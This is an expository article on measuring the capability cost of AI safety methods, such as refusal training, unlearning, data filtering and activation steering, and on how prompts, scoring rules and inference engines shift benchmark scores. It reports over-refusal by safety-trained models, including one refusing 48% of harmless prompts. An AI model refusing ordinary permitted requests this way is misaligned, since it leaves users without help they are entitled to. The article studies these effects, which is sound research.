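# Measuring the capability cost of AI safety methods when evaluation setups differ

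## Safety interventions, benchmark scores and capability cost

The capability cost of an AI safety method is the general ability that a model loses when developers apply the method. For large language models, researchers usually estimate this loss by running a standard test before and after the change and comparing the two scores. Papers on safety methods often include such a comparison and conclude that the model has kept its general ability. The reliability of that conclusion depends partly on how the researchers ran the test.

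A safety intervention is any change to a model or its training meant to make the model safer. In refusal and preference training, developers train an existing model further on refusals of harmful requests, or on people's choices between alternative answers. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer and its predictions serve as the reward. Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to culture a pathogen. Representation-level defences retrain a model so that its activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer, depart from their usual pattern once it starts to produce a harmful answer. Activation steering leaves the trained weights unchanged and adds a chosen vector to the activations each time the model runs. Developers can also filter the training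 data, deleting documents on dangerous subjects before training begins.

### From a question to a score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of three benchmarks that appear often in this literature, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced it, reports 14,079 test questions, but the usual count today is 14,042, as in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) and the documentation of EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks. A few of those questions are repeats, and AIMS's *MMLU*, a Stanford data page, counts 13,937 distinct ones.

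GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 1,319 of them as the test set. HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written programming problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, which average 7.7 per problem. Because the benchmarks differ in size, one question changes the score by 0.007 percentage points on MMLU, 0.08 on GSM8K and 0.6 on HumanEval. A model that fails three more HumanEval problems than before therefore drops almost two points.

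An invented question in the style of MMLU shows where a score comes from. A row in the benchmark file contains the text "Which planet has the shortest year?", the options Venus, Mercury, Mars and Earth, and a key marking the second option as correct. A harness, the program that runs the test, turns this row into a prompt. It letters the options A to D, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and usually puts an instruction and some solved examples before the question. EvalScope adds five examples by default, and its MMLU prompts average about 3,200 characters. For a chat model, the harness may also add markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The benchmark fixes little of this wording. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of MMLU and found that each prompted the same question differently.

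An inference engine, the software that runs the model (such as vLLM or llama.cpp), then computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose it gives 0.20 for "A", 0.31 for "B", 0.10 for "C", 0.05 for "D" and 0.32 for "The". Hugging Face describes two ways the harness can get an answer. It can compare the probabilities of the four letters and take the highest, which gives B, the right answer. Or it can have the model generate a reply and search that for an answer. The reply then depends on decoding, the rule that turns probabilities into text. If the rule always picks the most likely token, the reply starts with "The" and might be "The planet with the shortest year is Mercury". A human examiner would accept that, but an extraction rule that looks for a single letter would find none and record a zero.

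The scoring path is the method used to turn a model's output into a score, and it often depends on practical constraints. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that Stanford's HELM harness switched to reading the generated letter because many models, including Claude 3, are accessed through interfaces that do not provide token probabilities. Longer answers need more parsing. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, slides by Fourrier (2025) show a fixed closing sentence, beginning "Final answer is", that the model must produce so that software can find the result. When no parser is adequate, researchers often use a second model to judge the answer.

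Each MMLU answer is marked 1 or 0, and accuracy is the average over all questions. The evaluation setup is everything that affects this number other than the model and the questions: prompt, examples, scoring path, decoding, output limit, software and judge. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), by the developers of the widely used lm-eval harness, describes models' sensitivity to the setup as one of the main obstacles to reliable evaluation.

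### Capability change and its sign

Write $d$ for the capability change, in percentage points:

$$d = \text{score after the intervention} - \text{score before it}$$

A negative $d$ is a loss, and the capability cost is $-d$. Some papers subtract in the opposite order. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the score before minus the score after, so a positive tax there is a negative $d$ here.

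In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report results that give both negative and positive values of $d$. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. For another, they instead filtered out most existing discussion of AI. On one set of test scenarios, adding the documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, measured before any fine-tuning. Because the intervention takes place during pretraining, there is no earlier model to compare with, so the baseline is a sibling model trained on the ordinary text. After identical fine-tuning, the sibling scored 35% on GSM8K. The model with documents throughout its training scored 30%, so $d = 30 - 35 = -5$. A version with the documents only in midtraining,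 roughly the last tenth of the base model's training, scored 37%, so $d = +2$.

The same subtraction for all seven of their benchmarks gives this:

| Benchmark | AI discussion filtered out | Documents throughout | Documents in midtraining only | Documents at the very end only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 0 | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | −2 | −11 | −2 | −2 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0 | −5 | +2 | +1 |
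| PIQA (physical common sense) | −1 | −11 | −8 | −3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | −5 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean of the seven | −1.4 | −4.6 | −2.1 | −1.9 |

Tice and colleagues put the average loss from the added documents at two to four points, though the upper figure comes from rounded averages and is 4.6 when calculated from the individual rows. They also describe MMLU as largely consistent, which seems inconsistent with a six-point drop in two of the three versions. Every model had the same prompt examples and temperature, so a change of setup cannot explain the differences between columns. Random variation between training runs might, but pretraining is expensive and they could not repeat it to measure that variation. The +2 on GSM8K could therefore be a benefit of adding the documents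 late, or it could be chance.

Why would training on safety affect arithmetic in the first place? Sun and colleagues offer a mechanism. Let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradient of the safety objective, $g_i$ the gradient of the model's loss on some general task $i$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. A small step of safety training then changes the loss on task $i$ by roughly

$$-\eta \, \langle g_i, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

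Safety training makes the model worse at a task when the two gradients point partly in opposite directions, because their inner product is then negative and the task loss rises. When they point partly the same way, safety training also improves performance on the task. The proposed remedy removes from each safety update the part that lies along the gradients of a few general tasks. The paper presents interference between gradients as one of several causes of capability loss, including miscalibrated refusals and the sensitivity of benchmarks.

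Refusals need to be treated separately from lost knowledge, because a model can keep all its knowledge and still be less useful if it turns down harmless requests. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term "evasion problem" for the tendency of RLHF-trained models to give harmless but less helpful answers. Benchmark scores can conflate refusals with lost knowledge. If a model declines to answer an innocent MMLU question on virology, a harness that reads generated text records a zero, just as it would for a wrong answer. A harness that compares the probabilities of the four answer letters does not detect the refusal. An over-cautious model may therefore show a loss under the first scoring method and none under the second, even though its knowledge is unchanged.

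Accuracy does not reflect the extra computation a safety method requires. Sun and colleagues point out that methods that act while the model runs, such as external guards and steering, delay its answers. Safety training also takes computation, though the amount can be small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's RLHF-trained version of its language model GPT-3. The RLHF run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training.

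### The alignment tax

The older name for this cost is "alignment tax". The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI, and gives "safety tax" as a synonym. This definition covers money, time and effort as well as performance, but researchers who train language models mostly use the term for lost performance.

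*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the earliest measurements of an alignment tax. The intervention was only a prompt, 4,600 words of invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On HumanEval, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size, but the formatting of the passages affected scores much more than the prompt did.

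Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores relative to GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage) and French-to-English translation, and called this an alignment tax. When they mixed in further training on the kind of text GPT-3 originally learned from, the losses shrank on every dataset without lowering people's ratings of the answers. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged on the others.

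Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, treat the tax as a form of forgetting. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, they use the instruction-tuned model just before RLHF as their baseline, so they don't count any loss from the earlier tuning. As the reward of a 3-billion-parameter model rose during training, its translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while its common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. A single published $d$ therefore depends on when the developers stopped training. Of the remedies they tried, averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off. The synonym "Safety Tax" has also caught on. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use it as a heading in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, and a 2025 experiment on reasoning models has it as a title.

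The size of the alignment tax matters because developers choose whether to accept it. Ouyang and colleagues argue that a technique with a high tax might never be adopted, and that the tax gives people an incentive to use models that are more capable but less aligned. The EA Forum page credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses, getting developers to accept the tax through persuasion or coordination and reducing the tax itself. Tice and colleagues also count difficulty of implementation as part of the tax, which favours methods that fit into existing training.

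Some safety work appears to have a negative tax, meaning that it improves capabilities. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models on people's judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Small models suffered "severe" taxes, but at 13 and 52 billion parameters the trained models beat the same models without RLHF on tests with no solved examples in the prompt, and matched them on tests with examples. RLHF also improved the programming scores of models that had first trained on code. The paper's answer to whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models is "an almost-categorical no". If that is right, commercial self-interest is enough to get such methods adopted.

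I think the gain is real, though it may be weaker evidence about safety than it seems. A raw model continues text, whereas the trained one has learned to answer questions, and Bai and colleagues suspect that better instruction-following explains the programming result. The tie on tests with examples is consistent with this, because the examples show the raw model what the task is. Someone who asks a question without examples still benefits from the training. But that training combined helpfulness with harmlessness, and the main capability comparison is with a raw model. Isolating the effect of harmlessness training would require a comparison with a model trained only for helpfulness.

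Published HellaSwag results show how hard it is to combine findings from different papers. Ouyang and colleagues found that plain RLHF lowered the score, while Bai and colleagues found that RLHF raised it in their large models. The two teams started from different models, and only Bai and colleagues trained for harmlessness. Their evaluation setups may also have differed, since the same benchmark can be run in different ways. For example, Tice and colleagues ran MMLU with no solved examples and GSM8K with ten, while EvalScope's defaults are five and four. Every score also carries some chance error from the choice of questions and the training run. From the two published results alone, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the method, how much from the setup and how much from chance.

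## What published studies report about capability loss

Published estimates of capability loss range from zero to more than 40 percentage points. Many of the large losses occur in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

### Safety training of reasoning models

Training a model to reason can undo some of its earlier safety training, so developers may need to repeat the safety training afterwards. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability is lost when they do. They started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that gave harmful answers to 60% of their harmful test questions, compared with 17% for the ordinary chat model it came from. They then fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe replies. They tested two versions of this training data, DirectRefusal, in which each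 reply is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, which uses replies that contain long reasoning about the request.

DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5% ($d = -30.9$) on three benchmarks: AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (500 competition-style problems). The original chat model averaged 40.8%, so the safety training lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the test questions.

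Training on a thousand refusals more likely taught the model to copy the examples' style and stop after a brief thought, even on problems that need long reasoning, than erased nearly half of its mathematical ability. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

The capability loss also depended on the starting model. The smallest loss was for SafeChain on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose GPQA score fell from 55.6% to 54.5%. On the 198-question version of GPQA, that is a difference of two questions. Huang and colleagues suspect that SafeChain did little damage here because its text came from a larger DeepSeek-R1 model and so resembled what this model already wrote. The safety benefit was also small, with harmful answers falling from 51% to 42%. On a third model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers.

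Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) based a method on that suspicion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. (Tiansheng Huang co-wrote both papers.) They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words, and kept the original if the rewrite was too long or commented on the task. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered the average score of s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, from 57.8% to 18.5% on four benchmarks. Training on the rewritten examples lowered it to 48.7%. The headline improvement of 30.2 points is the difference between the two safety-trained models. The model trained on the rewritten examples still scored 9.1 points lower than it did before safety training.

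Average safety also fell in that comparison, from 99.5% to 96.3%, so part of the recovered accuracy may come from weaker safety training. The result on another safety dataset, R1-ACT, is better evidence for the method, because rewriting left average safety at 98.4% and doubled accuracy from 21.1% to 42.3%. On a third dataset, STAR-1, accuracy rose by only 3.4 points.

Sun and colleagues tested their gradient projection on ordinary chat models. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the projection, using supervised fine-tuning on safety data and then direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. MMLU fell only from 71.1% to 69.0%, but IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a length limit, fell from 67.3% to 43.3%. With the projection, the final scores were 70.0% on MMLU and 57.7% on IFEval. The model trained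 with the projection did better on two of four safety tests and worse on the other two, so these scores do not compare capability at equal safety.

A different team, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combined a gentler projection with reinforcement learning. Let $g_s$ be the safety gradient and $g_r$ the gradient for reasoning tasks. They replace $g_s$ with

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

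The formula changes the safety update only when the two gradients conflict, and then adds just enough of $g_r$ to make their inner product zero. But Sun and colleagues' projection removes the shared component even where it would have helped. Both arguments hold only to first order, meaning for small training steps.

Sun, Liu and colleagues describe the result as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". Their averages over five benchmarks support this, changing by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Individual scores varied more. The 7B model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the 14B model lost three points on MMLU.

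The training also included mathematics and programming problems, so practice on those may have offset losses from the safety training. When the team left out the reasoning data, the 7B model's LiveCodeBench score fell further, to 30.1%. When they instead left out the projection and its related sampling rule, the score was 32.5%, so those added only about a point on this benchmark. SAVeR² is good evidence that developers can make a model safer while keeping its average score, but weaker evidence of how much safety training alone reduces capability.

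### Unlearning

Unlearning appears to cause much less capability loss when measured by MMLU. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on TOFU, a test in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of those facts. The study applied each method to Llama 3 models of about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and ran MMLU with no solved examples. The score stayed within two points of the original in 41 of the 42 cases.

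The exception was RSNPO, which lowered the 8B model's score from 67.0% to 55.3%. It lowered the score by only 1.4 points at 1B and 0.7 at 3B, so tests on the smaller models would not have predicted the large drop at 8B. The median change across the 14 methods at 8B was −0.3 points, while the mean was −1.2, almost entirely because of RSNPO.

Unlearned models tend to recover the forgotten material after a little further training. Yin and colleagues trace this to the margin of the correct token $y$, which they define as

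$$m = \log p(y) - \log \max_{v \neq y} p(v)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. The margin is positive when the correct token is the model's first choice. Many unlearning methods stop pushing once $p(y)$ is small, which can leave the margin higher than in a model that never saw the material. The team's added step, margin calibration, keeps pushing in proportion to the remaining gap. In an attack that retrained the 1B models on twenty forgotten examples, it cut the average recovery score from 0.41 to 0.18.

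The loss in capability that came with this extra robustness varied widely. At 8B, eleven of the fourteen methods stayed within three points of their MMLU score before the step, but JensUn fell from 66.9% to 23.5%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. At 1B, JensUn lost only about three points. RMU lost more at the smaller size, falling from 46.8% to 26.8% at 1B but only from 65.8% to 64.3% at 8B. A loss measured at one size is therefore a poor guide to the loss at another, even with the same method and benchmark.

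### Changing the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their filter finds documents containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, then either deletes them or passes them to a classifier for a second check. The word list alone removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The resulting model scored 35.4% on a set of biothreat-related questions, compared with 43.0% for the unfiltered model.

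The team found no apparent overall loss of other abilities. Across four combinations of filters, the average score on MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag changed by −0.5 to +1.8 points. MMLU scores fell in all four models, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. LAMBADA scores rose in all four, by 7.0 points in one.

The seven-point rise on LAMBADA may be due to chance, since there is no obvious reason why removing virology text from the training data would make a model better at finishing passages of fiction. Two models trained separately on slightly different text will differ by chance, and the LAMBADA result suggests that such differences can be large. Chance could also affect the results for the alignment pretraining of Tice and colleagues, though their eleven-point drops on both ARC-Easy and PIQA are harder to explain that way.

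### Activation steering

Developers can choose how strongly to steer a model each time it runs, so the capability loss from a single steering method can vary. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of steering Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B. A malicious system prompt told the model to be dishonest or dismissive, and steering was meant to restore honesty or compassion.

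The simplest method steers every token equally. If $h$ is the activation, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength, the new activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The other two methods first check whether the token needs correcting. They compute $\rho$, the position of $h$ along the unit direction $\hat{v}$, and compare it with a threshold $m$ that separates honest from dishonest examples. (This $m$ is unrelated to the margin above.) One method moves any token below the threshold to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the threshold:

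$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat{v} \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

A token just below the threshold hardly moves, and one above it does not move at all.

All three methods largely restored the desired behaviour. On MMLU and two tests of chat quality, uniform steering reduced capability the most and reflection the least. This may be because uniform steering also disturbs tokens that were already fine. The fixed-target method reduced capability only when steering Llama towards honesty. Herbster and colleagues chose each method's layer and strength to maximise honesty or compassion while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence. A looser limit would have allowed stronger steering and probably led to larger losses.

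### The reported figures together

The table gives the main results for interventions that act during training. Scores are percentages. When an entry lists several benchmarks, its score is the average across them.

| Study | Intervention | Model | Benchmark | Before → after | $d$ | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | AIME24, GPQA, MATH500 | 63.4 → 32.5 | −30.9 | lm-eval |
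| Huang and colleagues | SafeChain | s1.1-32B | AIME24, GPQA, MATH500 | 63.4 → 56.3 | −7.1 | lm-eval |
| Huang and colleagues | SafeChain | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GPQA | 55.6 → 54.5 | −1.0 | lm-eval |
| Xie and colleagues | DirectRefusal | s1.1-7B | GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro | 57.8 → 18.5 | −39.3 | lm-eval, GPT-4o-mini as judge, 5,000-token limit |
| Xie and colleagues | DirectRefusal, rewritten | s1.1-7B | GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro | 57.8 → 48.7 | −9.1 | as above |
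| Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuning, then preference optimisation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 71.1 → 69.0 | −2.1 | described in an appendix |
| Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuning, then preference optimisation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | 67.3 → 43.3 | −24.0 | as above |
| Sun and colleagues | The same with projection | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | 67.3 → 57.7 | −9.6 | as above |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME24, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval, MMLU | 65.5 → 64.8 | −0.7 | exact match, unit tests, model as judge |
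| Sun, Liu and colleagues | SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | MMLU | 86.6 → 85.3 | −1.3 | model as judge |
| Yin and colleagues | Unlearning, median of 14 methods | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 67.0 → 66.7 | −0.3 | lm-eval, no examples |
| Yin and colleagues | Unlearning, RSNPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 67.0 → 55.3 | −11.7 | lm-eval, no examples |
| Yin and colleagues | Unlearning, JensUn plus margin calibration | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 67.0 → 23.5 | −43.5 | lm-eval, no examples |
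| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering by word list alone | 6.9B, from scratch | MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA, HellaSwag | 56.1 → 55.5 | −0.5 | lm-eval defaults |
| Tice and colleagues | Added documents throughout | 6.9B, from scratch | Seven benchmarks | 49.3 → 44.7 | −4.6 | 0 to 25 examples, depending on benchmark |

### What a single benchmark misses

MMLU is the most common benchmark in this table, but it is not very sensitive to some kinds of damage. The same safety training lowered Llama's score by two points on MMLU and by 24 on instruction following. Sun and colleagues also found that their projection raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 51.9% to 64.0%, relative to safety training without it, but lowered its MMLU score from 72.1% to 70.6%. The MMLU results alone would suggest that the projection increased the capability loss.

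The unlearning results show the same insensitivity, with MMLU barely reflecting large differences in how much nearby knowledge the methods damaged. TOFU's utility score combines nine measurements of how well the model still handles material it should have kept. After unlearning at 1B, the 14 methods had utility scores from 0 to 0.60, but their MMLU scores were all between 46.3% and 48.0%. A utility score of zero does not mean that the model has become useless, because the score is a harmonic mean and one very poor component can bring it to zero.

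Accuracy benchmarks can also miss needless refusals. The 7B SAVeR² model lost less than a point on average on these benchmarks. But when Sun, Liu and colleagues tested it on three sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as XSTest, its average refusal rate was 48%, compared with 5% before safety training. A second version, with extra training against over-refusal, had a rate of 22%.

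Sometimes a score falls too far for lost knowledge to explain it. Sun and colleagues ran a variant of the same safety training on Llama using LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The resulting model scored 10.3% on GPQA, although a model with no knowledge of science could score about 25% by guessing among the four options. More likely, the model declined to answer or answered in a form that the scoring rule did not accept.

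Test length also affects which losses a study can detect. Herbster and colleagues tested steered models in conversations of five or ten turns and found that uniform steering made them repeat themselves heavily, both within a reply and across turns. Multiple-choice questions cannot reveal this repetition because each answer is a single letter. These benchmarks are also almost entirely in English, so they would miss a loss confined to another language.

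A drop in a broad benchmark score can also include losses that the safety method was meant to cause. Full MMLU includes virology and other biology subjects, which a filter for biothreat material is likely to affect. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also scored 53 of its 57 subjects separately, leaving out the four closest to biology. They used high-school and college biology as a second test of whether the filter had removed harmless knowledge too.

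### Why the rows are hard to compare

The two DirectRefusal experiments are as close to a replication as any in the table. Both used the same data, learning rate, number of training passes and evaluation harness (lm-eval), on two sizes of the same reasoning model. The average loss was 31 points at 32B and 39 at 7B, but the averages cover different benchmarks, so they don't show that smaller models lose more. The 7B model lost more than the 32B model on MATH500 (71 points against 43) but less on GPQA (14 against 23). It started at 39.9% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, so it had only about 15 points to lose.

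The contrast between kinds of intervention is even less certain. The small losses in the table for unlearning were measured on MMLU, while most of the large losses for refusal training were measured on mathematics and other long problems. When Sun and colleagues used MMLU to measure refusal training, they too found a loss of only two points. The apparent difference between methods could therefore be largely a difference between benchmarks. Testing the unlearned models on mathematics would help to settle this.

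Results can be hard to compare even when two papers share a model. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, scores 76% on PIQA in that paper, but the baseline that Tice and colleagues built on it scores 66% in theirs. The two versions were trained differently in the later stages, and the two teams may also have prompted them differently. How much each difference contributed can't be determined from the published scores, and the gap is larger than most of the capability losses in either paper.

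Yin and colleagues scored the same unlearned 1B models with TOFU's usual evaluation software and with their own. Average utility was 0.44 with TOFU's software and 0.27 with theirs. Their main results table combines scores from TOFU's software before margin calibration with scores from their own software after it, so utility appears to fall from 0.44 to 0.11. With their own software for both, it falls from 0.27 to 0.11. About half of the apparent loss came from the change of software, as the team points out.

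## How prompts, scoring rules and software change a benchmark score

Yin and colleagues' utility scores fell when only the evaluation software changed. Other researchers have studied such effects directly by keeping one model fixed and varying one part of the evaluation setup. They found differences ranging from less than 0.1 to 93 percentage points. Most of the largest differences come from faults that a careful researcher can find and fix, but some come from reasonable choices about how to run a test.

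### The prompt

Any change to a prompt alters the probabilities of the next token at least slightly. Usually the model still gives the same answer, but when two answers are almost equally likely, a new phrase or an extra space can change which one it gives.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* cites Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), among others, as evidence that scores can depend on the exact wording and even the whitespace of a prompt. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested models with 24 reasonable prompts. On MMLU, the choice of prompt typically changed a model's score by four to five points, and by 11 at most. On MMLU-Pro, their harder benchmark with up to ten options per question, the score typically changed by about two points, and by 3.7 at most. They suspect that MMLU's scores are less stable partly because each question has only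 three wrong options.

The layout of the options seems to matter more than the wording around them. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ranked 11 open models by their MMLU scores and then made small changes to the test. Ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" barely affected the ranking. Changes such as replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols or always putting the correct option in the same place moved some models by up to eight positions. Llama-2-7B scored 41.8% on the original test, 66.4% when the correct answer was always A, and 23.4% when it was always D. This shows how strongly the model favoured A regardless of the question, although no real benchmark puts every correct answer there.

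The order of the solved examples in a prompt can also change a score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, and the original order produced the lowest score. Verma did not establish the cause. Reordering examples can't remove knowledge from a model, so the low scores may reflect answers that the scoring rule failed to recognise. Five orders on one model are also too few to show how large the effect usually is.

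### The inference engine

The harness passes the finished prompt to an inference engine. In theory every engine does the same calculation, and researchers often don't mention which one they used. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested whether the choice affects scores by running five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's transformers library as a reference.

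Each model ran with the same weights, numerical precision, GPU and output limit on every engine. The prompts were formatted in advance so that the engines would not format them differently. Each engine handled one question at a time and always chose the most likely token. Each score is the average of twelve runs with different random seeds. The table gives the gap in points between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each model and benchmark. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

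| Model | GPQA | GSM8K | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The 16.6-point gap is far from typical. The median gap is 3.3 points, and seven of the twenty gaps are one point or less. Even the median overstates how much two papers' scores would usually differ because of their engines, since each gap is between the highest and lowest scores from six engines.

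On GSM8K, three gaps are below half a point and two are above ten. Ollama gave the lowest score in both large cases, and Pape and colleagues traced much of the difference to two of its default settings. One adds a hidden token that marks the beginning of a text. The formatted prompts for these two models presumably already contained this token, so the models would have seen it twice. Removing the extra token raised Llama's score by 8.3 points and the DeepSeek model's by 7.4. Qwen3 4B, whose prompt format does not use this token, was unaffected.

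The other setting is a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. It is probably especially harmful in mathematics, where a solution has to repeat the same numbers. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the 16.6-point gap, so they must partly overlap.

LMDeploy also added the extra token for the DeepSeek model, which lowered the score by 4.7 points. With the four engines that didn't have this fault, the model scored between 78.2% and 78.5%. So for this model on GSM8K, almost all of the apparent effect of the engine came from settings that a user could correct.

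Smaller differences remain because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 to 101. Inference engines group their sums differently to save time, so they produce slightly different probabilities. The rounding differences can accumulate through the model's layers.

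The direction of these effects is hard to predict. Most of the engines use prefix caching, which stores and reuses the calculations for text that several prompts share. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points in Ollama but lowered it by 0.5 points in llama.cpp. The benchmark is so short that these are net changes of seven questions and one question. Pape and colleagues found no optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores.

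The gaps persisted when the team repeated the GSM8K tests on another type of GPU, where the largest gap was 17.2 points. Repeating a test on one engine would not have revealed them, because most engines gave the same score in all twelve runs. The engine can also affect safety measurements. For the DeepSeek model, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) varied by 8.9 points between engines.

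### Decoding

The engine's calculation gives every possible next token $i$ a raw score $z_i$. A temperature $T$ usually controls how random the choice of token is:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature above zero, the engine draws the next token at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs can give different answers. This matters most on benchmarks with few problems. *Lessons from the Trenches* warns that a small improvement on HumanEval might disappear if the researchers sampled again.

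At temperature zero, the engine always takes the token with the highest score. This removes the random draw but not the rounding differences. In the earlier example about the planet with the shortest year, "The" had a probability of 0.32 and "B" had 0.31. If rounding reversed their order, the reply would begin with the letter "B" instead of a sentence. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the reply could change too.

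Rounding can differ even within one engine, for example when the engine processes several prompts as a batch. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same prompt alone and in batches of different sizes, always at temperature zero. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the reply diverged from the single-prompt reply at the 58th token. In batches of 32 and 128, it matched the single-prompt reply. Later repeats with this model gave only one version of the reply, so the experiment shows that such changes can happen but not how often.

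A larger test compared FlashAttention and FlashInfer, two programs that compute attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. Switching between them in vLLM changed the text of 55% of Qwen3-8B's replies to 256 GSM8K questions, while repeated runs with the same program changed fewer than 1%. But accuracy moved only from 90.2% to 92.6%, a net difference of six questions, so most of the changed replies must have stayed right or stayed wrong.

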